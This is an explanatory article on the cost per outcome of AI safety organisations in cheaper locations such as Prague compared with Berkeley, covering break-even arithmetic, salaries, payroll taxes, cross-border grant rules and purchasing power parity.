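# Cost per outcome of AI safety organisations in cheaper locations

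## The dispute and the break-even calculation

AI safety organisations mainly work to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, by doing technical research, advising governments or training newcomers to the field. Most of them, and most of their funders, are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where staff and offices are expensive. Others work from cheaper places in Europe and Asia. A funder may therefore receive two similar proposals, one from Berkeley and one from Prague, with the Prague organisation asking for much less. The money would not necessarily achieve more in Prague, because the cheaper organisation may also produce less, or produce results that matter less.

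People in the field have argued about this since at least 2011. In April 2011, a blogger posted figures from the tax filings of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety non-profit in the Bay Area, as *SIAI Fundraising* (2011). One reader asked, half-jokingly, why an institute that spends donations on working time does not operate from somewhere cheaper, such as Thailand. Another answered that the staff need to meet collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States, and that flights and jet lag would outweigh the savings.

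The first argument for cheaper places is that a grant buys more working time where people accept lower pay. In *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, matthes (2026) made a similar argument about personal living costs to members of effective altruism ("EAs"), a movement with close ties to AI safety. The author lives in Sheffield, puts London housing at roughly three to six times the price, and argues that spare money lets people take risks, such as starting an organisation that might fail. The author also argues that hubs give most people less than they think after the first one to three months, noting that many friends in hubs work from home most days and go to two events a month or fewer. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post mainly about North American cities such as Seattle and Montreal, adds that mid-career professionals with settled lives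 often cannot move to the Bay Area, so an office in their own city brings in people whom the field would otherwise lose.

The opposing argument is that the saving is real but small compared with what an organisation gives up for it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to matthes, wrote that the cost of living usually matters little next to gains in productivity, information and choice of priorities, though he said he was not justifying the view there. Another commenter, Austin, offered a toy model in which a person can cut their expenses by at most 100% but can raise their impact tenfold or more, and concluded that people in AI safety should go to Berkeley or London. A third, ElliotTep, had moved home to Melbourne after six months in Oxford and four years in London, and suspected a large drop in impact despite going to conferences once or twice a year. Applied to organisations, the argument is that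 those far from the hubs lose access to funders and decision-makers, hire from a smaller pool, and achieve less as a result.

The evidence so far is mostly testimony. matthes concedes that the benefit of a hub is hard to measure, and lists two possible exceptions: teams that already share a location, and some people in AI safety, who benefit a lot from hearing news early through a local community. Nuño Sempere moved to Paraguay, saved 80–90% of his earnings there, and used the slack to start a project called Sentinel. But he thinks his impact might have been higher in the United States if living there had helped him raise more money.

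A researcher who moves from London to Sheffield on the same salary keeps the whole saving, and the employer's budget does not change. The funder gains only if the organisation pays less in the cheaper place, which leaves the researcher with less of the saving. matthes is wary of paying less in cheaper places because it may create odd incentives, while Henry Stanley, who used to run a start-up, defended paying more to people who come into an expensive office.

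### Prices, costs and outcomes

Organisations in cheaper places often cite costs when they ask for funding. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) asked donors to support a residence in Blackpool, in the north of England, that houses about 20 researchers and entrepreneurs at a time at "roughly half the cost of London or SF". *AI Safety Hub Serbia soft launch* sought about $30,000 to fund free office space, and cited low living costs and visa rules that let Russian and Chinese citizens work from Serbia. Talos, a European fellowship in AI policy, tells donors that a six-month placement costs €20,000.

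None of these figures is a cost per outcome. A half-price room only reduces the cost of an input, and the Blackpool residence was still only planning to measure its cost per outcome in 2026. A placement is closer to an outcome, but a donor presumably wants the policy work or career that follows. Comparing organisations therefore requires fixed definitions for a few terms.

The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, though this is a simplification. *There should be more AI safety hubs* also includes Oxford and Washington among the few cities that hold most of the field's talent, and gives honourable mentions to Singapore, Toronto and others. *Scaling AI safety in Europe* describes the field outside the major hubs as relatively scattered.

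The fully loaded cost of an outcome is everything an organisation spends to produce it, including salaries, payroll taxes, office space, travel, computing, administration and stipends. Comparing salaries alone will usually exaggerate the saving from a cheaper location, because a Prague organisation pays about as much as any other for a flight to San Francisco or an hour on a rented graphics processor.

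An outcome is a result that the funder cares about, such as a useful paper, a change in a law, or a person starting work in the field. Gross outcomes include all such results, whether or not they would have happened anyway. Attributable outcomes are only those that would not have happened without the organisation. For jobs, *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) gives a strict test, under which a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If a fellowship graduate takes a post that an equally able applicant would otherwise have filled, the gross count rises by one and the attributable count by roughly zero.

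Published figures of this kind are scarce. Only one of the 17 training programmes that Thomas-Walters audited gave a fully loaded cost per outcome. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* goes further, dividing an estimate of the quality-adjusted research years that each programme causes by the programme's cost.

### The break-even rule

In an invented example, an organisation in Berkeley spends $3.0 million a year, fully loaded, and produces 10 gross outcomes, at $300,000 each. One in Prague spends $1.8 million and produces 7, at about $257,000 each, so it produces fewer outcomes in total but more per dollar.

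The general condition follows from comparing outcomes per dollar. Prague does better when

Prague's outcomes ÷ Prague's cost > Berkeley's outcomes ÷ Berkeley's cost.

Multiplying both sides by Prague's cost and dividing both by Berkeley's outcomes gives

Prague's outcomes ÷ Berkeley's outcomes > Prague's cost ÷ Berkeley's cost.

The left side is the cheaper organisation's outcomes as a share of the hub organisation's. The right side is the cost ratio, here 1.8 ÷ 3.0 = 0.60. The cheaper organisation produces more outcomes per dollar if its share exceeds the cost ratio, so the cost ratio is its break-even point. Prague must produce six outcomes, 60% of Berkeley's ten, to match Berkeley's cost per outcome.

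| Prague's outcomes per year | Share of Berkeley's | Prague's cost per outcome | Cheaper per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | $360,000 | Berkeley |
| 6 | 0.60 | $300,000 | equal |
| 7 | 0.70 | about $257,000 | Prague |
| 8 | 0.80 | $225,000 | Prague |

At a 40% discount, Prague can produce almost 40% fewer outcomes than Berkeley and still cost less per outcome, so neither lower output nor the discount settles the dispute alone. A smaller discount requires higher output. An organisation that saves only 10% has to deliver more than 90% of the results, which leaves little room for any loss from being far away. If the Blackpool residence really halved the full cost of supporting a researcher, its residents would have to achieve a little over half of what they would have achieved in London.

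Austin's toy model looks weaker in these terms. It compares total amounts, so savings are limited by spending while impact has no ceiling. Per dollar, halving the cost does as much as doubling the results. The argument still holds if places differ more in what people achieve there than in what they cost, but that is an empirical claim. If Berkeley did multiply results by ten, a cheaper organisation would need a cost ratio below 0.10 to compete, and Prague's 0.60 would be far too high. The two sides disagree about whether the multiplier is ten or 1.2.

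### Four choices behind the figures

Prague's lead in the example is small. Its share of 0.70 is about 17% higher than the cost ratio of 0.60. The figures depend on choices about cost, currency, outcomes and attribution, and changing any one of these could remove the lead.

Suppose a Czech university lends the Prague organisation rooms and administrators worth $300,000 a year, and the organisation's budget leaves them out. Its fully loaded cost is then $2.1 million, the cost ratio is 0.70, and the two organisations tie on cost per outcome.

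A change in the exchange rate could have the same effect. If the Prague organisation spent all its money in Czech koruna and the koruna rose by a sixth against the dollar, its spending would rise from $1.8 million to $2.1 million without any change in its work. Converting at purchasing power parity, the rate at which money buys the same amount in both places, would give another cost ratio, though a funder who holds dollars has to pay at the market rate.

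Comparing ten outcomes with seven also assumes that every outcome is equally valuable. If Prague's were worth about 14% less on average than Berkeley's, its lead would disappear. Sceptics of cheaper locations expect something like this, because a policy paper from an organisation that rarely meets the officials concerned may be just as good but have less effect. Prague's outcomes could equally be worth more, for instance if it worked on a neglected problem.

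Discounting for attribution doesn't change the ranking if the discount is the same for both organisations. If each caused only half of its gross outcomes, Berkeley would have 5 at $600,000 each and Prague 3.5 at about $514,000 each, and Prague would still be ahead by the same proportion. Unequal discounts can remove that lead. If 70% of Berkeley's outcomes and 60% of Prague's were attributable to them, the counts would be 7 and 4.2. Prague would then have 60% as many outcomes as Berkeley on 60% of the budget, so their cost per outcome would be equal.

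With these corrections the condition reads

share of gross outcomes × relative value of an outcome × relative attribution > cost ratio,

where each relative figure is Prague's divided by Berkeley's, and the currency conversion enters through the cost ratio. Since the terms multiply, modest errors add up quickly. Four errors of 4% each, one for each choice and all flattering Prague, would account for its entire lead. A gap of 17% between two real organisations should not persuade a funder of much unless the underlying figures are a good deal better than those that most programmes publish.

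### The assumption that money is scarce

Even with perfect figures, the rule assumes that the funder will spend any savings on something comparable. A funder who picks Prague over Berkeley gives up three outcomes and keeps $1.2 million. The funder comes out ahead only by spending that money on further outcomes at less than $400,000 each ($1.2 million divided by three). At Prague's price, it would fund between four and five. If no other good proposal arrives and the money goes unspent, the field has three fewer outcomes.

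Some people in AI safety doubt that the field is short of money. *There should be more AI safety hubs* mentions in passing that AI safety is generally "not bottlenecked on money". In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025), a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, wrote that key institutions compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified people. They regularly ask him for names, and he often has fewer to offer than he would like. He was arguing for more spending on training, so he plainly thought money could help. But a funder short of researchers should look at outcomes per researcher rather than per dollar, and lower salaries don't improve that ratio. A researcher who gets more done in Berkeley should then work there, almost regardless of the rent. The shortage is also a reason to have an office in Prague that has little to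 do with prices, because an office there can hire people who would never have moved to California.

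## What staff cost in different cities, and what else a budget pays for

Staff are usually the largest expense for an organisation that does research or policy work. At AIM, a London charity that trains people to found new charities, they make up over half of all spending. Moving to a cheaper city also changes salaries more than any other expense, so arguments for cheap locations tend to start with salaries. But some employers pay about the same wherever their staff live, and a substantial part of the budget doesn't depend on location.

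### Advertised pay

Few AI safety organisations publish salaries, and fewer still advertise the same job in two cities. GovAI, a London research centre that studies how to govern AI, comes closest. Its *Research Fellow* (2025) offered £80,000 to £100,000 in London and more in the Bay Area. A similarly worded advertisement on the jobs site Escape the City, apparently for a later round of the same post, listed £84,000 to £103,500 for London and $134,500 to $170,000 for Washington. At $1.35 to the pound, London pay is about 17% below Washington pay, although London is a main hub.

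Most other advertisements cover one place or region. In late 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, offered $180,000 to $200,000 for a policy lead in San Francisco or Washington. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, offered a specialist in EU law €75,000 to €135,000 in Brussels. *Policy Expert AI in Europe* (van Putten, 2026) advertised a post in Brussels or Paris at €66,400 to €75,000. Giskard (2026), a Paris company that helps businesses use AI safely, offered a researcher €60,000 to €90,000 plus shares. The Future Society, a policy non-profit with its head office in Boston, has a single scale for Europe, which runs from €53,900 for an analyst to €91,500 for a senior associate (*AI Governance Roles, European Team*, 2026).

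Pay in Prague varies widely between employers. ACS Research, a small group that studies the psychology of language models and the long-term effects of AI on society, advertised posts in October 2025 at $80,000 to $300,000, with the same range whether recruits worked in Prague, London or the Bay Area. Czech academic employers pay far less. The Czech Academy of Sciences offered 55,000 to 80,000 koruna (CZK) a month before tax in *Tenure track research positions in complex networks and brain dynamics*, and CZK 54,000 to 72,000 in *Research Fellow / Postdoc positions* (2026). Charles University offered CZK 60,000 to 120,000, presumably also a month, for a post on a European language-model project.

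The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with remote staff, can hire in most countries. The salary for its June 2026 Institutional Resilience Researcher vacancy ranged from $60,000 for a junior researcher to $200,000 for a senior one. IAPS adds 10% to salaries in Washington and San Francisco and 5% in London.

The dollar figures below use round rates of $1.35 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro and 21 koruna to the dollar.

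| Place | Post | Advertised pay per year | In dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area or Washington | Policy lead, Center for AI Safety (2024) | $180,000–200,000 | same |
| London | Research fellow, GovAI (2025) | £80,000–100,000 | $108,000–135,000 |
| London | Any staff post, including operations, AIM (2026) | £40,000–90,000 | $54,000–122,000 |
| Paris | Safety researcher, Giskard (2026) | €60,000–90,000 plus shares | $69,000–104,000 |
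| Paris or Brussels | AI policy expert, van Putten (2026) | €66,400–75,000 | $76,000–86,000 |
| Brussels | EU policy post, Future of Life Institute (2025) | €75,000–135,000 | $86,000–155,000 |
| Anywhere in Europe | Policy staff, The Future Society (2026) | €53,900–91,500 | $62,000–105,000 |
| Prague, London or Bay Area | Researcher, ACS Research (2025) | $80,000–300,000 | same |
| Prague | Postdoctoral researcher, Czech Academy of Sciences (2026) | CZK 648,000–864,000 | $31,000–41,000 |
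| Remote, most countries | Researcher, all grades, IAPS (2026) | $60,000–200,000 | same |
| Berlin, Singapore, Tokyo, Indian cities | No comparable post with a stated salary | – | – |

The gaps in the last row are serious because Asian cities often come up in this argument. For Berlin, the best substitute is The Future Society's European pay scale, and for the Asian cities it is IAPS's. Elsewhere, employers don't publish salaries. *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), a recruitment post by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, gives no salary. Pour Demain Europe's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* (2026) promises a "competitive salary package" in Brussels, and the Czech Technical University in Prague uses a similar phrase for a senior post in AI safety.

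Some places outside the main hubs are expensive too. The Future of Life Institute's salary range for Brussels goes higher than GovAI's for London, and rents in Singapore are among the highest in the world. Seniority often affects pay more than the city does. At IAPS, the best-paid researcher earns over three times as much as the worst-paid, while moving from Prague to San Francisco adds 10% to pay. Comparing average salaries in two cities can therefore mislead if one organisation hires graduates and the other hires people with ten years' experience.

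### Payroll taxes and benefits

Employers pay payroll taxes and social contributions on top of salaries. American employers pay 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, but the 6.2% for Social Security applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. British employers pay National Insurance of 15% on earnings above £5,000 a year. Czech employers pay 33.8%, of which 24.8% goes to social security and 9% to health insurance. Rates are roughly 40% in France, 25–27% in Belgium, 21% in Germany and 15% in Japan, though ceilings in several countries reduce the rate on high salaries. Employers in Singapore pay 17%, up to a monthly ceiling, into a savings fund for citizens and permanent residents, but not for most foreign staff. The standard Indian contribution to the employees' provident fund is 12% of basic pay.

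Employers can still pay a lot for benefits where payroll taxes are low. Czech payroll contributions pay for health cover that an American employer has to buy from an insurer. The Center for AI Safety offers medical, dental and vision insurance for staff and their dependents, and a 4% pension match. In Britain, where the state provides health care, GovAI adds a 10% pension contribution and a £5,000 annual wellbeing budget. With these benefits and National Insurance, a GovAI researcher on £90,000 costs about £116,750, or about 30% more than the salary, excluding private health insurance and office space.

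Organisations could spare funders this arithmetic by publishing the budgeted cost of employing each person, which is a better basis for comparison than salary. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to charity, says it does this for each team member. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, makes a similar correction in its pay formula by deducting the compulsory British pension contribution from its British employees' wages.

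### What the salary gap leaves out

In the running example, each organisation has ten staff. Berkeley pays them $180,000 on average and spends another 15% on payroll taxes and benefits, known as on-costs. Prague pays $70,000 and adds 35%. The budgets look like this:

| Item | Berkeley | Prague | Prague ÷ Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1,800,000 | $700,000 | 0.39 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $270,000 | $245,000 | 0.91 |
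| Computing | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.00 |
| Office and administration | $330,000 | $175,000 | 0.53 |
| Travel | $100,000 | $180,000 | 1.80 |
| **Total** | **$3,000,000** | **$1,800,000** | **0.60** |

A salary in Prague is 39% of one in Berkeley. With payroll taxes and benefits included, Prague's payroll is 46% of Berkeley's ($945,000 against $2.07 million), and its whole budget is 60%. Prague therefore needs more than six outcomes for every ten in Berkeley to have a lower cost per outcome, not the four that a funder would estimate from salaries alone.

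The total ratio is an average of the ratios for each item, weighted by each item's share of Berkeley's budget. Salaries are 60% of that budget, so the 61% saving on salaries lowers the total by about 37%. Computing raises the average because it costs the same in both cities. Travel raises it further because staff away from the hubs have to visit them. ACS Research warns applicants twice about "lots of travel", mostly to conferences and research retreats, and Pour Demain Europe expects researchers who live elsewhere to travel to Brussels often. The example allows $18,000 per person for travel in Prague and $10,000 in Berkeley.

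If both organisations double their computing, to $1 million each, the totals become $3.5 million and $2.3 million. Prague still saves $1.2 million, but the ratio of its costs to Berkeley's rises to 0.66. If Prague produces seven outcomes to Berkeley's ten, Prague's lead in outcomes per dollar falls from about 17% to about 7%. If neither spends anything on computing, the cost ratio is 0.52. So, other things being equal, a laboratory that trains large models saves a smaller share of its budget in a cheap location than a group that mainly writes.

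The 15% allowed for taxes and benefits in Berkeley is probably too low. Social Security and Medicare take 7.65%, and a pension match like the Center for AI Safety's takes another 4%. That leaves about $6,000 a person for health insurance, which is too little to cover most families. At 25%, the Berkeley budget would be $3.18 million and the cost ratio would drop to 0.57.

The $70,000 salary for Prague is more doubtful, because ACS Research's advertised range starts at $80,000. The cost ratio would be about 0.65 at $80,000 and 0.83 at $120,000. With seven outcomes to Berkeley's ten, Prague would cost more per outcome once its average salary passed about $92,000, if nothing else changed. ACS Research's range extends well above that, but the advertisement doesn't show what its Prague staff earn.

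### Three professors for $150,000

On an online forum about AI safety grants, one participant claimed that $150,000 a year would hire three top professors from Eastern European universities full time, and that they would be happy with the arrangement. For that reason, the participant was considering research hubs outside the most expensive cities.

Another participant said that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get the money at once, but that such people don't apply. The participant added that professors who can run their own projects cost much less overall than researchers who need supervision, because mentors and managers are scarce too.

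A third participant disputed the salary figure. Housing around Dallas costs a third to a fifth of what it does in the Bay Area, so $150,000 buys a comfortable life there. But a skilled researcher in Dallas can find work that pays more, sometimes much more, so a salary has to compete with other offers as well as cover living costs. Professors may turn down better-paid work because of family, independence or belief in the cause, but this participant would not want a funding strategy to depend on that.

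The reply was that few such offers exist in Eastern Europe. Wages there are generally low because other people can and will do the work for less, and many good researchers don't know that AI safety jobs exist or what they pay. Remote work and a better culture than at many universities also make these jobs attractive. On this account, a generous local salary is good value as long as other employers overlook these researchers.

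Czech job advertisements support part of the original claim. A total of $50,000 a person, including employer contributions of 33.8%, covers a salary of about $37,400, or about CZK 65,000 a month. That is in the middle of the Czech Academy of Sciences' tenure-track range. Charles University's *Assistant Professor in Digital Humanities or Computational Social Sciences* (2025) offers less, up to €2,400, presumably a month. So $150,000 can pay for three early-career academics in Prague at ordinary rates, though top professors presumably earn more.

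People who build AI systems have better offers in Prague. *Senior Machine Learning Research Engineer*, a page on a jobs site, lists Prague posts for a machine learning engineer at CZK 960,000 to 1,473,000, presumably a year, and for a lead AI engineer at CZK 1,312,000 to 1,680,000. Together, these ranges run from about $46,000 to $80,000. The participant's warning about competing offers therefore applies more to machine learning researchers, while the reply to it applies more to lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. The running example's $70,000 would match most of these industry offers.

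AI safety organisations also compete with each other for staff. A policy researcher in Prague can apply to IAPS, whose middle grade pays $71,000 to $100,000, without moving. The more employers hire remotely on such terms, the harder it gets for a Prague organisation to recruit at local rates. Even quite small pay gaps can lose a candidate. AIM reports that it lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a difference of around £5,000 a year.

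Low pay can also shift a cost to staff rather than remove it. *NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* argues that an employee who takes a pay cut is in effect a donor, so someone who gives up €100 of pay towards a result that costs donors €3,000 has contributed about 3% of it. If each of Prague's ten staff could earn $30,000 more elsewhere, together they would forgo $300,000 a year. Counting this as a cost would eliminate Prague's lead. A funder who cares only about its own money can leave the $300,000 out, but when staff can't live on their pay, the employer tends to bear some of the cost eventually. In AIM's survey of April 2026, 47% of staff relied on support from a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and AIM has since raised its average salary by roughly £10,000.

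### How pay policies shrink the saving

The example assumes that staff in Prague earn local rates. Many non-profits with staff in several countries set pay differently, and their pay policy can affect staff costs more than housing prices in Prague do.

Animal Charity Evaluators left the cost of living out of its pay formula. It treats the choice of where to live as a personal expense, like the size of a home or owning a car, and it didn't want to cut someone's wages sharply for moving to a cheaper country. It accepted that paying less in cheaper places might have made its money go further. IAPS uses nearly a single pay scale. It justifies its 5% and 10% bonuses by the value of meeting people face to face in London, Washington and San Francisco, and doesn't mention rent.

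Partial adjustment lies in between. Freeman (2023), in *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits*, explained that Giving What We Can adjusts half of the base salary for the local cost of living. The formula is

local salary = base salary × (0.5 + 0.5 × local cost of living ÷ cost of living at the base).

If Prague cost half as much to live in as Berkeley, a $180,000 Berkeley salary would become $135,000 in Prague, a 25% cut. AIM's policy has the same effect, with London as the base. Giving What We Can's *Research Associate*, a remote post from 2026, gives only the top of the resulting range, $75,000.

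The table shows the effect of each policy on the Prague organisation, again assuming that living costs in Prague are half those in Berkeley. Only pay and on-costs change.

| Pay policy | Prague salary | Prague's total cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local market rate | $70,000 | $1.80 million | 0.60 |
| Full adjustment for living costs | $90,000 | $2.07 million | 0.69 |
| Half adjustment | $135,000 | $2.68 million | 0.89 |
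| Same pay, with a 10% bonus in Berkeley | about $164,000 | $3.06 million | 1.02 |
| Same pay everywhere | $180,000 | $3.29 million | 1.10 |

The last three ratios are 0.02 to 0.06 too high because Czech social security contributions stop above a ceiling. Even after correcting for this, Prague is at least as expensive as Berkeley when pay is equal, because its payroll taxes and travel cost more. With half adjustment, Prague would have to produce about nine outcomes for every ten in Berkeley to match Berkeley's cost per outcome. If it produces seven, its cost per outcome is lower only under the first two policies, and only slightly lower under the second.

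A global pay scale can be set below Berkeley's market rate, though. If the Prague organisation paid $85,000, about the middle of IAPS's researcher grade, its cost ratio would be 0.67. An organisation on such a scale saves money by paying its hub staff less than the local market rate, which it can do without leaving the hub if people accept the lower pay.

In the comments on Freeman's post, Nuño Sempere objected that adjusting pay for location subsidises people who live in expensive places and removes a reason for the community to move somewhere cheaper. He also said that an employer that picks the best candidate before working out the salary never considers whether someone almost as good would cost much less. Freeman replied that hiring managers do weigh location and cost when they make an offer. Jason, another commenter, defended partial adjustment. He said many mid-career people settled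 in expensive cities before remote work was common, and now have homes that cost 10% of their value to sell, and partners and children who can't easily leave. He thought unadjusted pay would put many of them off, which would be a real loss while most of the community lives in such places.

A commenter called Larks argued that people in expensive areas may be more productive on average and have better alternatives, so adjusting salaries for living costs roughly matches what the market would pay anyway. If so, part of the salary gap between Berkeley and Prague reflects a difference in productivity, and a funder who pays the lower salaries also gets less output per person on average. Nobody in the thread offered data on how much of the gap this explains.

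### Sending money abroad

Much of the field's funding is American, and paying an organisation abroad takes more paperwork than paying one in Berkeley. When a US private foundation funds a foreign organisation, US law taxes the foundation at 20% of the grant by default. To avoid this, the foundation can obtain written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity. Otherwise it must check the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement on how the recipient will use the money, collect reports on the spending and declare the grant to the tax authority. Public charities are exempt from these rules, but they must still keep control over how a foreign recipient spends their money.

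Individual American donors generally can't deduct a gift made directly to a foreign charity. Many foreign organisations therefore raise money through an American charity that takes a fee, often 5% or more. A 5% fee would add $90,000 to the Prague organisation's budget and raise the cost ratio to 0.63.

Legal fees take up a larger share of small grants, because they hardly depend on the grant's size. If legal advice for a grant cost $10,000, it would add well under 1% to the Prague budget, but it would equal a third of the roughly $30,000 that AI Safety Hub Serbia was looking for.

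India is far stricter, partly because its government is wary of foreign influence. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010, a non-profit must register with the Home Ministry, or get permission for a particular grant, before it accepts money from abroad. Registration normally requires three years of activity, so a new organisation has to seek permission for each grant. Under amendments made in 2020, recipients must receive the money through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, cannot pass it on to other organisations, and can spend at most 20% of it on administration, down from 50%. A hub in Bangalore therefore could not use foreign money to make small grants to other Indian groups.

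The rules count managers' pay as administration, along with rent and office costs, so the cap is tighter than it looks. An Indian organisation with Prague's $1.8 million budget, all of it from abroad, and two managers among its ten staff would spend about $364,000 on administration, just over 20% of the budget. The law doesn't cover payment for services at commercial rates, so a foreign funder can sometimes buy a defined piece of research from an Indian company under an ordinary contract, but that suits a single project better than an institute's running costs.

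## Exchange rates and purchasing power

The Prague organisation pays its staff and rent in koruna, so its cost in dollars depends on the conversion rate. Banks use the market exchange rate, while economists comparing living standards more often use purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in local prices. At market rates, the Prague organisation costs 60% as much as the Berkeley one. With its local spending converted at PPP, it costs 85% as much, and producing seven outcomes for every ten in Berkeley would no longer be enough to match Berkeley's cost per outcome.

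### From price surveys to price levels

The Singapore Department of Statistics' *Latest Results from the 2021 International Comparison Program* (2024) explains PPP with a hamburger. If a Big Mac sells for US$5.65 in America and S$5.90 in Singapore, its PPP is 5.90 ÷ 5.65, or S$1.04 per US dollar. At a market rate of S$1.37 per US dollar,

price level = PPP ÷ market exchange rate = 1.04 ÷ 1.37 = 0.76.

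An American tourist who changes dollars at a bank therefore pays 76% of the price at home.

The International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates, does the same for whole economies, 176 of them in 2021. National agencies collect prices for a common list of precisely defined items. According to *ICP 2021*, statisticians first compare prices item by item, such as for two kinds of rice, and take the geometric mean of the price ratios as the PPP for rice. They then average rice with the other categories, weighting each by its share of spending. Czechs and Americans spend differently, so the statisticians calculate this average once with each country's weights and take the geometric mean of the two results. A final adjustment ensures that comparing Czechia directly with the United States gives the same PPP as comparing them through Germany.

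For most categories without usable prices, the ICP uses the PPPs of related categories. For exports and imports it uses market exchange rates, because collecting the prices would cost too much.

For years after 2021, the World Bank updates most countries' PPPs using relative inflation. For richer countries, it can use newer figures from the OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat coordinated a comparison of consumer prices in 36 countries for 2025, according to Statistics Finland's *International price comparison 2025*.

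The table gives price levels for the whole economy, with the United States at 1.00.

| Country | 2021 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.83 | 0.77 (2024) |
| France | 0.81 | 0.75 (2024) |
| Japan | 0.90 | 0.63 (2024) |
| Czechia | 0.55 | about 0.63 (2026) |
| Singapore | 0.60 | 0.60 (2021) |
| India | 0.28 | 0.29 (2022) |

The 2022 and 2024 figures are OECD data from *Comparative price levels* (2026), a table by the Japanese labour research institute JILPT. The euro has risen since 2024, so German and French prices are now closer to American prices than they are in the table. At $1.15 to the euro, instead of the 2024 average of about $1.08, their price levels would be roughly 0.82 and 0.80.

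The Czech figure for 2026 is about 0.63, which is GDP per head at market rates ($39,795) divided by GDP per head at PPP ($63,550), both International Monetary Fund estimates. A cruder calculation gives the same result. Erste Group's *Price levels for households lower than EU average* puts Czech household prices at 88% of the EU average in 2024, and *Ravnishta na potrebitelski ceni v ES*, from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, puts German ones at 108% in 2025. By this calculation, Czech prices are about 81% of German prices and 63% of American ones. The calculation mixes different years, and household prices with economy-wide ones, so the match is partly luck. The example below rounds the Czech price level to 0.6.

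Small differences in the table mean little. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights* describes PPPs as approximations, subject to sampling and measurement errors. In notes on the data, reproduced by Our World in Data, the World Bank advises against using price levels for strict rankings and recommends them for cost-of-living comparisons only "with limitations".

### Cities and national averages

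A national price level averages over cheap and expensive places, and AI safety organisations are mostly in the expensive ones. In the United States, regional price parities express local prices as a percentage of the national level. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *How much does it cost to live in your area?* (2026) lists 2024 figures for 387 metropolitan areas, from 83.6 in Monroe, Louisiana, to 115.6 in the San Francisco area, which includes Berkeley.

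The Czech price level is therefore 0.60 ÷ 1.156, or about 0.52, of Berkeley's, which is close to the half assumed in the earlier comparison of pay policies. But Prague is also more expensive than the rest of Czechia. If its premium were the same 15.6%, the two corrections would cancel and Prague's price level would be 0.60 of Berkeley's. Correcting for Berkeley alone would then be less accurate than using the national figures. The ICP reports price levels for whole economies, while *Comparing Costs of Living across World Cities* (Nakamura, Harati and colleagues, 2021) compares cities.

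Housing accounts for much of the San Francisco area's 15.6% price premium over the national average. *Regional Price Parities* (2026), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the area's housing index at 194.7 in 2024, nearly double the national average of 100. The index uses existing tenants' rents, so a researcher who signs a new lease now may face a larger premium. The area's all-items index fell from 122.3 in 2018 to 115.6 in 2024, and its housing index fell from 227.1 in 2020 to 194.7 in 2024.

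Singapore's national price level can also mislead, even though the country is a single city. In 2021 it was about the same as Czechia's today, despite Singapore's very high rents. The ICP covers everything in GDP, including government services and investment. Most Singaporeans also live in public housing that most foreigners cannot buy. To compare housing between Asia and other regions, the ICP uses the size and quality of the housing stock instead of comparing rents directly. A foreign researcher renting a private flat in Singapore can expect to pay much more than a price level of 0.60 implies.

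### What the conversion is for

The cost ratio should use market exchange rates, whether the funder holds dollars, pounds or euros, because a grant costs the funder the amount that leaves its account. Prague's local expenses, for example, come to $1.12 million, or about CZK 23.5 million at 21 koruna to the dollar. A funder who holds dollars could have spent that $1.12 million on something else, whatever consumer prices are in Czechia.

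PPP is the better rate for judging how well staff can live on their pay. At market exchange rates, the average Prague salary of $70,000 is 61% less than Berkeley's $180,000. At a price level of 0.6, it buys what about $117,000 would buy at average American prices, or about $135,000 at Bay Area prices. A researcher in Prague therefore has about 25% less purchasing power than one in Berkeley, before tax and ignoring how much more expensive Prague is than the rest of the country. A funder might use this to judge whether staff are likely to stay, but it doesn't change what the grant costs.

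PPP can also help to measure the resources a project uses, such as working time and floor space that other people in Czechia could have used. Health economists who compare treatments across countries haven't settled on one method. WHO-CHOICE, the World Health Organization's programme for comparing health interventions, has usually reported costs in international dollars, which are converted at PPP. The Disease Control Priorities project, which looks for good value in health spending in poorer countries, has used US dollars at market rates. Under CHEERS, a widely used checklist for reporting economic evaluations, researchers can choose the conversion method but should state it, along with the currency and price year. Analysts who use PPP may apply it only to local inputs, such as nurses' time, and convert the cost of imported drugs and equipment at the market rate.

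That split suits a research organisation too, but a general PPP is still an imprecise measure for one. The ICP's basket contains food, rent and roads, and prices within such baskets vary widely. In the EU in 2025, education prices ranged from 42% of the average in Romania to 334% in Luxembourg, according to *Household consumption price levels in the EU* from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute. No general basket gives the price of an AI safety researcher's time. The Berkeley and Prague organisations each employ ten people, so someone interested in the labour they use could count staff instead.

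### The same budget at different rates

Prague's $1.12 million of local spending covers salaries, payroll taxes, benefits, office and administration. The other $680,000 goes on computing and travel, which have international prices. Dividing the local spending by 0.6 gives about $1.87 million, and adding the $680,000 gives $2.55 million. This raises the cost ratio from 0.60 to 0.85.

At a cost ratio of 0.85, Prague would need 8.5 outcomes for every ten in Berkeley to match Berkeley's cost per outcome. Prague's seven outcomes would appear to cost about $364,000 each, compared with $300,000 in Berkeley, so a funder relying on this ratio would choose Berkeley. Prague's outcomes would actually cost the funder about $257,000 each.

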